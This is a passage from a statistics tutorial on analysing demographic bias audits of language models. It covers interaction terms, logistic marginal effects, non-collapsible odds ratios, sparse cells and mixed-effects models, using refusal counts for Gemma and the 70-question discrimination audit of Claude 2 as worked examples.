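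Two gaps may not differ significantly from each other even when their p-values are much further apart than 0.049 and 0.051, which fall on opposite sides of an arbitrary line. Gelman (2019), in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, uses p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which most researchers would call strong evidence and no evidence, respectively. They correspond to estimates 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If each gap in the audit has a standard error of 1 point, then the gaps are 2.8 points in politics and 1.3 in gender. The difference is 1.5 points, with a standard error of √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 and a p-value of about 0.28.

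In Gemma's Singaporean counts, the stated gap is −1.9 points, with a p-value of 0.12, and the Singlish gap is −3.7 points, 7.7 standard errors from zero. The change between the two gaps has a p-value of 0.15, so the counts are weak evidence that the gap differs by cue, even though only the Singlish gap is significant on its own. These figures again assume independent responses. In Haq and Saldías's mixed-effects model, which allows for the repeated fragments, the stated gap is also significant, although its estimated size is almost the same.

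Separate significance tests can also miss a difference between topics. Suppose the gap is +1.5 points in politics and −1.5 in gender, each with a standard error of 1 point. Neither gap is significant, but they differ by 3 points, which is 2.1 times the standard error of the difference. An auditor who looked only at the separate tests would report no bias in either topic.

The methodology blog Data Colada lists this reasoning as one likely reason so many small studies of interactions appear to succeed. An easy remedy is to report the difference between the gaps with its own confidence interval.

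### Why interactions need more data

That interval is often disappointingly wide. Take a balanced design with two groups, two topics and N independent responses, each with standard deviation σ. The average gap compares two means of N/2 responses, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four means of N/4 responses:

√(σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

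The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the average gap. In his original post (2018), Gelman also assumes that a typical interaction is half as large as the main effect. The interaction's ratio of effect to standard error is then a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times the data.

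The loss reduces statistical power, the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. An 80 percent chance of detecting a main effect requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero. An interaction half that size, with a standard error twice as large, would be 0.7 standard errors from zero, and the chance of detecting it is 10 percent. The estimates that did reach significance in Gelman's simulation were also misleading, averaging 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true value.

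When the refusal rate is near 20 percent, σ is about 40 percentage points. An audit then needs about 12,500 independent responses in total to detect a 2-point gap with 80 percent power, and about 200,000 to detect a 1-point change in that gap between two topics with the same power.

The figure of 16 depends on how large the interaction is, and some of Gelman's commenters object that there is no general reason to expect half the main effect. He agrees that it is a starting point:

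| Gap in topic A | Gap in topic B | Average gap | Interaction | Data needed relative to the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | the same |

Gemma's Black–White gap is near the bottom of this range. It averages 4.6 points across the stated and dialect conditions and changes by 7.4 points between them, so testing the change takes only about 1.5 times as much data as testing the average. This multiple is unusually low because one of the two gaps is close to zero. Changes between ordinary topics are likely to be smaller. Auditors who find no overall gap and then search for one within topics are relying on the tests with the least statistical power.

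Part of the cost is avoidable when the same prompts can appear under both conditions. A fragment about politics can't also be about gender, but any fragment can carry a name in one version and a dialect in another. The auditor can then compute the change in the gap within each fragment. If the two gaps have equal variances and a correlation of ρ across fragments, the variance of the change divided by the variance of the average gap is

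4 × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With no correlation, the ratio is 4 and the standard error is twice as large as before. With a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is 1.33 and the standard error is only 15 percent larger than before. This smaller increase depends on the same fragments producing large gaps under both cues, which an auditor would have to check in a pilot.

Young and Matthews used this design to test whether model settings affect bias in pain treatment. For each clinical case and patient identity, they measured the gap between the model's answers for that patient and for the White male patient, then subtracted the gap with reasoning off from the gap with reasoning on. They made the same comparison between low and high reasoning effort, and between two numerical precisions of one model. They then averaged the differences and resampled whole cases to obtain confidence intervals. Separately, they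 estimated how far each setting moved the answers for all patients together. A setting that makes a model prescribe more opioids to everyone may leave the gap between patients unchanged, so the two estimates should be kept apart. The same subtraction can compare audit formats, such as the rating and ranking tasks in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment.

### Three-way terms

A three-way interaction measures how much a difference in differences varies. If switching from a stated identity to dialect lowers the Black–White gap by 12 points on political prompts and by 3 on gender prompts, the three-way term is −9.

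Adding three-way terms changes what the two-way coefficients mean. In Haq and Saldías's regard-gap model with two-way terms only, the coefficient for Singaporean × Implicit is 0.02, with three asterisks. It is a difference in differences that the model assumes to be equal in every topic. In the three-way model, the coefficient is 0.01 and not significant. It is now the difference in differences for gender prompts alone, estimated from roughly a quarter of the fragments.

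Interaction terms can still be informative. In the three-way model of similarity, switching from a stated Singaporean identity to Singlish raises similarity on gender prompts by 0.02 more than the corresponding switch for the White group. The three-way terms for politics, race and religion are each −0.01, so the extra increase is roughly half as large for those topics. The equivalent terms for African American English all round to zero.

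In a balanced design with three two-level factors, a three-way interaction combines eight means, each from N/8 responses. Its standard error is 8σ/√N, four times that of a main effect. If the two-way interaction is half the size of the main effect, and the three-way interaction is half the size of the two-way, matching the main effect's relative precision would take 256 times the data. Few audits are large enough to detect a three-way interaction unless it is very large, though smaller ones can be detected in outcomes that vary little, such as the similarity scores.

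### Testing a whole set of interactions at once

A model with three groups, four topics and two kinds of cue has 17 interaction terms: 6 for group by topic, 2 for group by cue, 3 for topic by cue, and 6 three-way terms. Reading their p-values one at a time is a poor way to find out whether the gap varies, partly because some will be significant by chance.

The individual interaction terms also depend on the reference category. Suppose the gap between two groups is 2 points for gender, 12 for politics and 12 for religion. With gender as the reference, the terms for politics and religion are both +10, so two topics appear to differ from the reference. With politics as the reference, the terms are −10 for gender and 0 for religion, so only one does. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, found this problem in published survey experiments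 that ask people to choose between profiles with randomly varied features. The choice of reference could change the sign, size and significance of differences between subgroups. They recommend reporting the averages for each subgroup and testing all the interactions together.

A joint test fits the regression with and without the set of terms and compares the results. For models fitted by maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the observed data most probable, the test statistic is twice the increase in the log-likelihood. Haq and Saldías report −2,877.4 for their additive refusal model with prompt effects and −2,805.7 for the one with all 11 two-way terms. The statistic is

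2 × (2,877.4 − 2,805.7) = 143.4

If every interaction were zero, a statistic above 19.7 would occur about 5 percent of the time. The additive model is clearly inadequate, whichever categories serve as references.

The joint test covers 11 terms that bear on several questions, so it cannot by itself show whether Gemma's group gaps depend on topic. Six of the terms let the gap between groups vary with topic, and just one of those is significant at the 5 percent level in the published table, and only narrowly. The strong results are in terms that involve the cue. To test whether the gaps depend on topic, an analyst would have to remove the 6 terms that let them vary with topic, keep the other 5, and refit the model.

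Unlike Leeper and colleagues, Schad and colleagues prefer comparisons chosen in advance to a joint test, which does not show where a difference lies. In an audit, the choice should depend on what the auditor expected beforehand. If the auditor predicted a wider gap in politics than in the other three topics, a single contrast can test that prediction with more power than a joint test of 6 terms. Without a prediction, the joint test is a reasonable first step before interpreting individual topics.

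Haq and Saldías report that three-way terms significantly improved the fit of the similarity models, but their table gives the larger model a lower log-likelihood (60,788.7) than the smaller one (60,794.6). That can't happen under ordinary maximum likelihood, because setting the larger model's extra coefficients to zero gives the same fit as the smaller model. The likely explanation is restricted maximum likelihood, a common way to fit linear mixed-effects models, which estimates the variances after removing the part of the data that the group, topic and cue terms explain. Adding terms changes what is removed, so the log-likelihoods of the two models are not comparable and the larger model can have the lower value. The log-likelihoods of the regard-gap models also fall as terms are added, from 6,054.8 to 6,033.5 and then 6,016.0.

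A valid test requires refitting both models by ordinary maximum likelihood. Some software does this automatically when an analyst compares the models, so the published p-value may well be correct. But readers can't reproduce it from the table, because the values there give a test statistic of −12.

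## Marginal effects for yes-or-no outcomes

A refusal rate must lie between 0 and 100 percent, but a linear regression can predict values outside that range. Logistic regression, the usual alternative for yes-or-no outcomes, avoids this by working with odds. If p is the probability of a refusal, the odds are p/(1 − p). When the stated identity was Black, Gemma refused 637 times and completed 1,564 responses, so the odds of refusal were 637/1,564 = 0.407. When the stated identity was White, they were 455/1,746 = 0.261.

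The model is linear in the natural logarithm of the odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × Black

For these two conditions, b₀ is log(0.261) = −1.345 and b₁ is log(0.407 / 0.261) = 0.447. The log odds can take any value, but converting them back to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^−(log odds)) always gives a number between 0 and 1.

Raising e to the power of b₁ gives an odds ratio of 1.56, so the odds of a refusal were 56 percent higher for the Black version. The probability of a refusal was 40 percent higher, and the bias gap was 8.3 percentage points. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the outcome is rare.

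### One odds ratio, several gaps

An odds ratio does not correspond to any single gap in percentage points. Suppose the odds ratio between Black and White names is 2 on every prompt:

| Rate for White names | Odds | Doubled odds | Rate for Black names | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.041 | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 40% | 0.667 | 1.333 | 57.1% | 17.1 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

A small change of b in the log odds changes a probability p by about b × p(1 − p). The multiplier p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and about 0.02 when p is 2 percent. A logistic regression with one group coefficient and no interaction terms therefore implies different gaps in refusal probability between groups from topic to topic, as long as the topics have different refusal rates.

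### Computing the average marginal effect

The average marginal effect summarizes these different gaps in one number. The computation takes four steps:

1. Fit the logistic regression to all rows.
2. Set the cue to White in every row, whatever it really was, and predict each row's probability of a refusal.
3. Set the cue to Black in every row and predict again.
4. Subtract the first prediction from the second in each row, and average the differences.

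*Predictors and Socio-Demographic Disparities in STEM Degree Outcomes* (2024) applies this method to British students, predicting each student's outcome as if the student were Black and then as if the student were White. At least one of these predictions is hypothetical for each student, whereas in an audit the model receives both versions of each prompt, so the auditor can check the predictions against data.

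If half the prompts are like the first row of the table and half are like the second, the average marginal effect is (1.9 + 17.1) / 2 = 9.5 points. If four fifths are like the first row and the rest are like the second, it is 5.0 points. The average marginal effect depends on the mix of prompts, just as the group coefficient did in the additive linear model.

When the regression contains product terms, the analyst has to recompute them in steps 2 and 3. A row changed to "Black" also needs a new value in the "Black × Politics" column. Norton, Wang and Ai (2004), in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, warned that two commands in the statistics program Stata treated the product as an unrelated variable and so returned wrong marginal effects. Current packages usually handle this correctly if analysts declare the interaction in the model formula, but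 not if they multiply the columns by hand.

In a balanced audit, the average marginal effect may equal the difference between the observed rates. A logistic regression with a separate coefficient for each condition makes the average prediction in each condition equal to the observed rate. Gemma received the same fragments in all six conditions, so with or without topic in the regression, the average marginal effect of stating a Black identity instead of a White one is 8.3 points, which is the difference between 28.9% and 20.7% before rounding. Computing marginal effects is more useful when the groups receive different prompts, when some responses are missing, or when the regression has random intercepts.

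### An interval in percentage points

Software estimates standard errors for the coefficients, which are in log odds. The delta method converts them to probabilities by multiplying by the slope of the curve, p(1 − p). For the stated Black identity, the log odds have a standard error of √(1/637 + 1/1,564) = 0.047. The slope is 0.289 × 0.711 = 0.206, so the refusal rate has a standard error of 0.97 points. The same steps give 0.86 points for the stated White identity. The gap's standard error is

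√(0.97² + 0.86²) = 1.30 points

which gives an interval from 5.7 to 10.8, the same as a direct calculation from the two rates. With more terms in the model, the software works out how much the average marginal effect changes with each coefficient and combines those slopes with the coefficients' variances and covariances. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) uses an R package called margins, which does all of this in one command.

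The bootstrap produces a confidence interval without calculating slopes. The analyst draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all versions of a drawn prompt together, refits the regression, and recomputes the average marginal effect. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. This takes longer, but it allows the interval to be asymmetric, as it should be when a refusal rate is close to zero.

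### The product term is a ratio of odds ratios

In a linear regression, the coefficient on Black × Politics is the change in the gap, in points. In a logistic regression, e raised to that coefficient is the odds ratio in politics divided by the odds ratio in gender. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, pointed out that the logistic coefficient differs from the interaction in probabilities and can have the opposite sign. Norton and colleagues recount that a review of 13 economics journals found 72 articles from 1980 to 2000 that used interaction terms in nonlinear models, and none interpreted the coefficient correctly.

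The interaction in probabilities requires four predictions:

p(Black, politics) − p(White, politics) − p(Black, gender) + p(White, gender)

If White names have a refusal rate of 2 percent on gender prompts and 40 percent on politics prompts, and the odds ratio is 2 in both topics, the product coefficient is zero. In probabilities, however, the gap between groups is 1.9 points on gender and 17.1 points on politics, so the interaction is 15.2 points.

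It is just as easy to construct an example in which the sign reverses. Suppose the rates are 50 percent for White names and 70 percent for Black names on gender prompts, and 5 and 14 percent on politics prompts. The odds ratio rises from 2.3 to 3.1, so the product coefficient is positive, even though the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 9. *Interactions in Logit Regressions: Why Positive May Mean Negative* (Simonsohn, 2017) explains such cases.

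Gemma's refusal counts show how much this matters in a real audit. The table compares the two scales by how much the gap from White changes between the stated identities and the dialect conditions. The 95 percent intervals are calculated from the published counts and assume independent responses.

| | Change in the gap (points) | Ratio of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −7.4 (−10.3 to −4.6) | 0.77 (0.57 to 1.04) |
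| Singaporean | −1.9 (−4.4 to 0.7) | 0.19 (0.12 to 0.33) |

For the Black group, the odds ratio is 1.56 between the stated identities and 1.20 between African American English and the bare request. The ratio of the second to the first is 1.20 / 1.56 = 0.77. The standard error of its logarithm is 0.156, the square root of the sum of 1/count over eight cells, four of refusals and four of completed responses.

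The two columns lead to opposite conclusions about which gap changes between the two kinds of cue. In percentage points, the Black–White gap clearly changes and the Singaporean–White gap may not. In odds, the Singaporean–White gap clearly changes and the Black–White gap may not. Haq and Saldías's logistic regression without random intercepts, which also includes topic, gives almost the same ratios, 0.75 for Black–White and 0.19 for Singaporean–White, and only the second is significant.

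### What "no interaction" would look like

The columns use different definitions of an equal change. The refusal rate fell from 20.7 to 4.5 percent between the two White conditions. If the rate for the stated Black identity fell by the same number of points, it would be 28.9 − 16.1 = 12.8 percent under African American English. If the odds of refusal fell by the same proportion instead, the rate would be 6.9 percent.

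| | Stated identity | Expected rate, same change in points | Expected rate, same change in odds | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 28.9% | 12.8% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| Singlish | 18.8% | 2.7% | 4.1% | 0.8% |

The observed 5.4 percent is far below 12.8 percent but not very far below 6.9 percent. For Singlish, the observed 0.8 percent is closer to the expectation calculated in percentage points than to the one calculated in odds, and the contrast is sharper when the standard errors are taken into account.

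Economists have argued about which of these comparisons is right, mostly in studies that estimate a policy's effect with a difference in differences. Puhani (2008), in *The Treatment Effect, the Cross Difference, and the Interaction Term*, objected that Ai and Norton's quantity is not the effect of the policy. He defines the effect as the observed outcome minus the outcome the model predicts without the product term. For African American English, this difference is 5.4 − 6.9 = −1.5 points. The difference always has the same sign as the product coefficient.

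Barkowski (2021), in *Interpretation of nonlinear difference-in-differences*, showed that both sides can be right, because each answer follows from a different assumption about what would have happened without the policy. Ai and Norton's quantity is the effect if the groups would have changed by the same number of percentage points, and Puhani's is the effect if they would have changed equally on the transformed scale, here log odds. Both assumptions can hold only if the groups started at the same rate or the comparison group didn't change. The assumption of equal changes in points can also produce impossible expected rates, such as −6.1 percent after the change for an identity with a stated refusal rate of 10 percent.

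Unlike a policy study, an audit observes every condition, so measuring the gaps requires no such assumption, but calling the difference between them an interaction does. Haq and Saldías write that the significant interaction for Black users confirms that African American English removes the penalty almost entirely. The bias gap does nearly vanish in percentage points, but the odds of a refusal fell by a similar proportion when White users stopped stating an identity. The raw odds ratios therefore give little evidence of a special effect for Black users.

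In 2018, the editors of the *American Sociological Review* told authors not to judge interactions in logistic models by the product coefficient, declaring that "the case is closed". *Testing for interaction via average change in probabilities* disputes this with data on about 563,000 traffic stops in San Francisco. In a logistic model with a product term, the gap between Black and other drivers in the probability of a vehicle search was 10.4 percentage points for men and 4.4 for women, a difference of 6.0. Without the product term, the difference was still 4.8 points and highly significant. If both factors matter and the model has no product term, the difference in probabilities can't be zero, so with a large enough sample, it will always be significant and look like an interaction.

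*Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on models of social networks, names the two sources. A nonzero product coefficient is a "conceptual" interaction, and the part that comes from the curve alone is "mechanical". The mechanical part matters just as much to users, because a gap of 17 points affects more people than a gap of 2. But it is weak evidence that a topic makes the model treat the groups differently in some new way.

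Greene (2010), in *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models*, doubts that significance tests are informative here and recommends other ways to examine the effects. For an audit, the simplest way is to report the rate in every cell, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the scale. The conclusion does not depend on the scale when the gap changes direction. For example, if Black names get more refusals than other names in politics but fewer in gender, the interaction has the same sign in percentage points and in odds. Neither of Gemma's gaps changes direction between the stated and dialect conditions, so both conclusions could depend on the scale.

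### Choosing a scale

Percentage points are the better scale for questions about consequences. A gap of 8.3 points means 83 extra refusals per 1,000 requests, and a company or regulator can compare that number across topics, add it up, or weigh it against a cost. Odds are more useful for asking whether a cue affects the model equally strongly in settings with very different refusal rates. An odds ratio of 2 is possible whether the starting rate is 2 percent or 40 percent, but a rate of 2 percent cannot fall by 17 points.

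Medical researchers have a similar choice between absolute and relative measures, and they generally report both. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the main reporting guideline for clinical trials, recommends giving both for every yes-or-no outcome. Relative measures tend to vary less with the baseline risk, but on their own they can make an effect on a rare outcome look larger than it is.

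Sociologists have largely moved away from odds ratios. Jann and Karlson (2023), in *Marginal odds ratios*, found that mentions of "odds ratio" in *American Sociological Review* articles fell from 32 in 2010–2015 to 9 in 2016–2021, while mentions of "marginal effect" rose from 2 to 11. They think the shift may have gone too far, because many theories are about relative differences. In a companion article, *Marginal Odds Ratios*, Karlson and Jann (2023) propose averaging the predicted probabilities for each group, then computing an odds ratio from those averages. In Gemma's balanced data, this marginal odds ratio equals the 1.56 computed from the total counts. It avoids a serious problem with the odds ratios in most regression tables.

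### Why the odds ratio grows when prompts get their own intercepts

In Haq and Saldías's additive logistic regression, the odds ratio for Black is 1.52. It rises to 4.19 when they add a random intercept, which gives each prompt its own baseline tendency to produce a refusal. Adding the random intercept to the model with interactions raises the odds ratio from 1.71 to 8.01, though in that model the coefficient applies only to stated identities in prompts about gender, the reference topic. All four models use the same responses, and the raw gap between the stated identities remains 8.3 points.

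The odds ratio changes because it means something different in each model. Such a jump usually suggests that the first regression left out a confounder, but that can't be the reason here because every condition has the same prompts.

Take the earlier example in which half the prompts have a White refusal rate of 2 percent, half have 40 percent, and the odds ratio is 2 for every prompt. The average rate is 21 percent for White names and 30.5 percent for Black names. The odds ratio between those averages is

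(0.305 / 0.695) / (0.21 / 0.79) = 1.65

Both numbers are correct. The conditional odds ratio, 2, compares two versions of the same prompt. The population-average odds ratio, 1.65, compares all the responses to Black names with all the responses to White names. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible because pooling the prompts changes it even in a perfectly balanced design. Pooling doesn't change the gap in points in such a design, because the average of the gaps equals the gap between the averages.

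*Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) uses a similar example to show that the population-average odds ratio moves closer to 1 as the baseline rates move further apart. According to *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026), the discrepancy arises even if the treatment has the same odds ratio for everyone, and disappears when the treatment has no effect.

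Gemma's baseline refusal rate varies widely between prompts. Gemma refused only 18 times in the Singlish condition, so it can have refused at most 18 prompts in all six conditions. It refused about 700 prompts in some conditions but not others, and never refused the remaining two thirds. A model with random intercepts gives those never-refused prompts extremely low baseline odds, and a refusal remains very unlikely even when those odds are multiplied by 4 or 8. The conditional odds ratio can therefore be large even though most prompts show no difference between groups.

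The same thing happens when an analyst compares matched pairs, even without random intercepts. In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, 953 pairs favored the White name and 443 favored the Black name. For matched pairs, the conditional odds ratio is the ratio of those counts, 2.15, although the gap was only 2.12 percentage points.

For a logistic model with normally distributed random intercepts, *Estimation of logistic regression parameters for complex survey data* (2023) gives an approximate conversion:

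population-average log odds ratio ≈ conditional log odds ratio / √(1 + c² × intercept variance)

where c = 16√3 / (15π), or about 0.588. Applied to the published estimates for Black, the formula gives:

| Model | Intercept variance | Conditional odds ratio | Divisor | Converted odds ratio | Odds ratio reported without random intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 78.33 | 4.19 | 5.30 | 1.31 | 1.52 |
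| With interactions | 100.44 | 8.01 | 5.98 | 1.42 | 1.71 |

The formula accounts for the direction of the change and most of its size, but it shrinks the odds ratios too much, probably because the intercepts aren't close to normally distributed. A variance of 100 means a standard deviation of 10 on the log-odds scale, so a prompt one standard deviation above the average would have about 22,000 times the odds of a refusal. When a prompt never produces a refusal, the data show that its intercept is low but not how low, so the estimate depends on the assumed normal distribution. The variance and the conditional odds ratio therefore probably depend heavily on that assumption.

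Large conditional estimates are easy to misread. Haq and Saldías conclude that the odds of a refusal were 99.88 percent lower in the conditions without a stated identity. That figure comes from the additive model with random intercepts and describes the change in odds for any given prompt. Over all prompts, refusals fell from 1,506 to 237 out of 6,603, so the odds fell by 87 percent.

### Averaging over the prompts

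Predictions from a model with random intercepts also need to be averaged over those intercepts. Many programs can set the random intercept to zero, which gives the prediction for a prompt in the middle of the distribution. That prediction may be very different from the average prediction across all prompts.

Suppose the intercept variance is 100 and the average refusal rate for the stated White identity is 20.7 percent. By the same approximation, the middle prompt then has a refusal rate of about 0.03 percent. An odds ratio of 8 raises it to about 0.26 percent, a gap of about 0.23 points. To describe the whole set, the analyst draws many intercepts from the fitted distribution, adds each one to the log odds, converts each result to a probability, and then averages the probabilities. With the same inputs, this gives a rate of about 27 percent for the Black version and a gap of about 6 points.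 The observed gap is 8.3 points, and the difference again suggests that a normal distribution fits these prompts poorly.

Haq and Saldías's own average marginal effects are much closer to the raw gaps. They report 7.5 points for the stated Black identity (raw gap 8.3), −1.8 for the stated Singaporean identity (−1.9), 0.6 for African American English (0.9) and −3.5 for Singlish (−3.7). This suggests that the software averaged over the prompts' estimated intercepts in some way. But they also write that refusals dropped "to zero percent" in the implicit conditions, where the observed rates were 5.4, 4.5 and 0.8 percent. That statement would make sense if it were based on predictions for a middle prompt.

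### The case for a plain linear model

Given these complications, an auditor might reasonably fit an ordinary linear regression to the 0s and 1s, which economists call a linear probability model. Its coefficients are already in percentage points, and its product terms measure changes in the gap. In a balanced audit, its group coefficients also stay the same when the analyst adds topics or prompt intercepts. Jann and Karlson's search found that mentions of the linear probability model in the *American Sociological Review* rose from 3 to 16 between the same two periods.

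The usual objection to linear regression is that it can predict impossible rates. An additive linear regression on Gemma's counts, with one effect per group and one for not stating an identity, predicts a refusal rate of 0.2 percent for Singlish. Adding topic to the model pushes the prediction for gender prompts below zero, because gender had the fewest refusals of the four topics. This matters if the auditor wants to predict refusals for a particular kind of prompt, but it has little effect on the average gap between groups. The problem disappears if the model has a separate coefficient for every cell.

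Standard errors are a more practical concern. Ordinary least squares assumes that every row has the same error variance, but a yes-or-no outcome has variance p(1 − p). That variance is 25 times as large for the stated Black identity as for Singlish. With one pooled variance, every comparison between two conditions has a standard error of 0.97 points. With a separate variance for each condition, the standard error is 1.30 points for stated Black against stated White and 0.48 for Singlish against the bare request. The pooled figure therefore understates the uncertainty in the first comparison and overstates it in the second. Robust standard errors, which most software offers as an option, correct this.

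A constant effect in percentage points is often implausible when baseline rates vary widely. If a cue adds 8 points on prompts with a 20 percent refusal rate, few auditors would expect it to add 8 points on prompts that are almost never refused. A logistic curve produces smaller gaps near 0 and 100 percent, so it may extrapolate better to a new mix of prompts, though an auditor has to check that it fits.

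For a balanced audit that estimates an average gap, the linear model with robust standard errors is usually the best choice. Logistic regression is more useful for unbalanced data with very uneven baseline rates. Agreement between the two models is a useful robustness check for average gaps, which should be nearly equal. For interactions, however, Barkowski warns that using both kinds of model can mix incompatible assumptions. A linear product term and a logistic one test different hypotheses, as Gemma's counts show, so a disagreement between them doesn't mean that either result is fragile.

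### Cells with few or no refusals

The ratio of 0.19 for the Singaporean conditions depends on the 18 refusals in Singlish. The term 1/18 contributes 77 percent of the variance of the ratio's logarithm, and the other seven cells contribute the rest. If there had been 24 Singlish refusals, the ratio would be 0.26, but the change in the gap would move only from −1.9 to −1.6 points.

Dividing the data by topic makes the cells even smaller. Eighteen refusals over four topics average 4.5 per topic, which may be why Haq and Saldías fitted three-way interactions for similarity and regard but not for refusals. Outright refusals are rarer, with 2 for Singlish. The standard 95 percent interval for that rate runs from −0.03 to 0.22 percent, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 0.02 to 0.33 percent.

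Logistic regression fails when a cell has no refusals. Suppose 500 prompts get 8 refusals with one name and none with the other. An odds ratio closer to zero always fits these data better, so the coefficient has no finite estimate. Statisticians call this separation. Some programs warn the user, while others print a huge negative coefficient with an even larger standard error and a p-value near 1, which a reader could mistake for evidence of no difference.

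A traditional remedy adds half an observation to each cell. The odds ratio becomes

(0.5 / 500.5) / (8.5 / 492.5) = 0.06

with an interval from 0.003 to 1.006. Firth's penalized likelihood generalizes this correction to regressions with many terms, and in a simple comparison of two groups it gives the same estimate. But the interval is misleading because it assumes that the logarithm of the estimate varies symmetrically. An exact test uses the pairs directly. All 8 prompts with different results went the same way, and the chance of that under equal treatment is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.008. Firth's method works better with intervals that follow the shape of the likelihood, which most implementations can compute. A Bayesian model with a prior that rules out absurdly large odds ratios is another option, but with so few refusals the answer will depend on the prior. An auditor can also merge sparse topics,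 preferably before seeing the results.

None of these methods can recover an odds ratio for Qwen, which had no refusals in any condition. Adding half an observation to each cell would give an odds ratio of exactly 1, but only because of the correction. A linear regression would be no better, since it would give a gap of zero with a standard error of zero. But if a condition's true refusal rate were above 0.14 percent, the chance of seeing no refusals in 2,201 independent responses would be less than 5 percent. Any gap in Qwen's refusal rates on these prompts is therefore likely to be a small fraction of a percentage point, although the odds of refusal could still be many times higher in one group than in another.

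## Mixed-effects models: estimating a gap for every topic

Interaction terms can give each topic its own gap when there are four topics, but with 70 they would add 69 coefficients for every group, most of them too imprecise to be useful. A mixed-effects model instead treats the topics as draws from a larger population and describes their gaps by an average and a standard deviation.

The simplest version has random intercepts:

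y = b₀ + b₁ × Black + uⱼ + error

Here uⱼ is the amount by which prompt j shifts everyone's score above or below the average. A regression with prompt fixed effects estimates each uⱼ as a free coefficient. A mixed-effects model assumes that the uⱼ are normally distributed around zero and estimates their standard deviation. That assumption lets the model estimate a topic coefficient, which prompt fixed effects would absorb. Haq and Saldías could therefore give every fragment its own intercept and still estimate an effect for politics.

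Random intercepts let some prompts score higher than others, but b₁ is the same for every prompt, so the gap between groups is too. Random slopes let the gap vary. With topics as the units, the equation is

y = b₀ + uⱼ + (b₁ + vⱼ) × Black + error

Now b₁ is the average gap and vⱼ is the difference between topic j's gap and that average. The regression also estimates τ, the standard deviation of the topic gaps. If the average gap is 3 points, τ is 5 points and the topic gaps are normally distributed, about 27 percent of topics have a gap in the opposite direction.

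### Why intercepts alone can make the interval too narrow

Suppose an auditor tests ten topics and finds an average gap of 3 points. The prompts within each topic are numerous enough to give each topic's gap a standard error of 2 points, and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 5. The standard error of the average is then

- with random intercepts only: 2 / √10 = 0.63
- with random slopes: √((2² + 5²) / 10) = 1.70

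The first standard error gives a 95 percent interval from 1.8 to 4.2, and the second gives one from −0.3 to 6.3. Using four times as many prompts per topic would halve the first standard error but lower the second only to 1.61, because the sample would still contain only ten topics. The narrower interval is correct for a claim about these ten topics alone but too narrow for a claim about topics in general.

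When each prompt has only one response per group, a regression can't separate a prompt's gap from noise. The error term contains both, so a comparison of two groups needs no random slope by prompt. With more than two conditions, a model with only random intercepts also assumes that responses to the same prompt are equally similar between any two conditions. Haq and Saldías's stated Black and stated White prompts differ by one word, but both differ much more from the Singlish prompt. If closer wording produces more similar responses, a single error variance overstates the uncertainty in the comparison between stated Black and stated White prompts and understates it in comparisons of either with the Singlish prompt.

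### The 70-question audit of Claude 2

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, fitted an early model with random slopes. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions on people, such as whether a landlord should approve a rental application. "Yes" was supposed to be the better outcome for the person. Each question has one version for every combination of nine ages from 20 to 100, five races and three genders:

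70 × 9 × 5 × 3 = 9,450 prompts

Each prompt stops just before the answer. The outcome is the log odds of "yes", calculated from the probabilities that Claude 2 assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. Because the outcome is continuous, a linear mixed-effects model is enough.

In matrix form the regression is

y = Xβ + Zu + ε

where β holds the coefficients shared by all questions and u holds each question's departures from them. Every question has its own intercept and its own slopes for age, for two gender contrasts and for four race contrasts. If these eight random effects can all be correlated, their variances and correlations take 36 parameters, which is a lot to estimate from 70 questions.

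The reference person is a 60-year-old white man. White and male are ordinary reference categories. Age 60 is the reference because it is the average of the nine ages, and standardizing age sets the average to zero.

Tamkin and colleagues call each shared coefficient a discrimination score. A score of zero means that the average log odds of "yes" are the same as for the reference person. A score of +1 raises a 50 percent probability of "yes" to 73 percent. When it wasn't told to avoid discrimination, Claude 2 gave more favorable answers to women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and less favorable ones to people over 60. The scores for race were smaller when a name indicated the person's race. These findings describe an older model, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

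As a check, Tamkin and colleagues also computed the differences within each question and averaged them. The results were similar, as they should be in a balanced design. This agreement helps check the code, but it doesn't test the assumption that the slopes are normally distributed.

Anyone who wants to repeat the analysis has to correct the published code. The R formula in the appendix lacks the vertical bar that marks which coefficients vary by question, and it names the outcome "prob_yes", although the analysis uses log odds. The random-effects term should be `(1 + age + gender + race | template_id)`.

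### Recent scores on the same questions

Researchers still use the 70 questions. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) turned them into 151,200 prompts in English and Dutch for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. GenderBench's *discrimination tamkin* test uses them to compare how often each gender gets a "yes".

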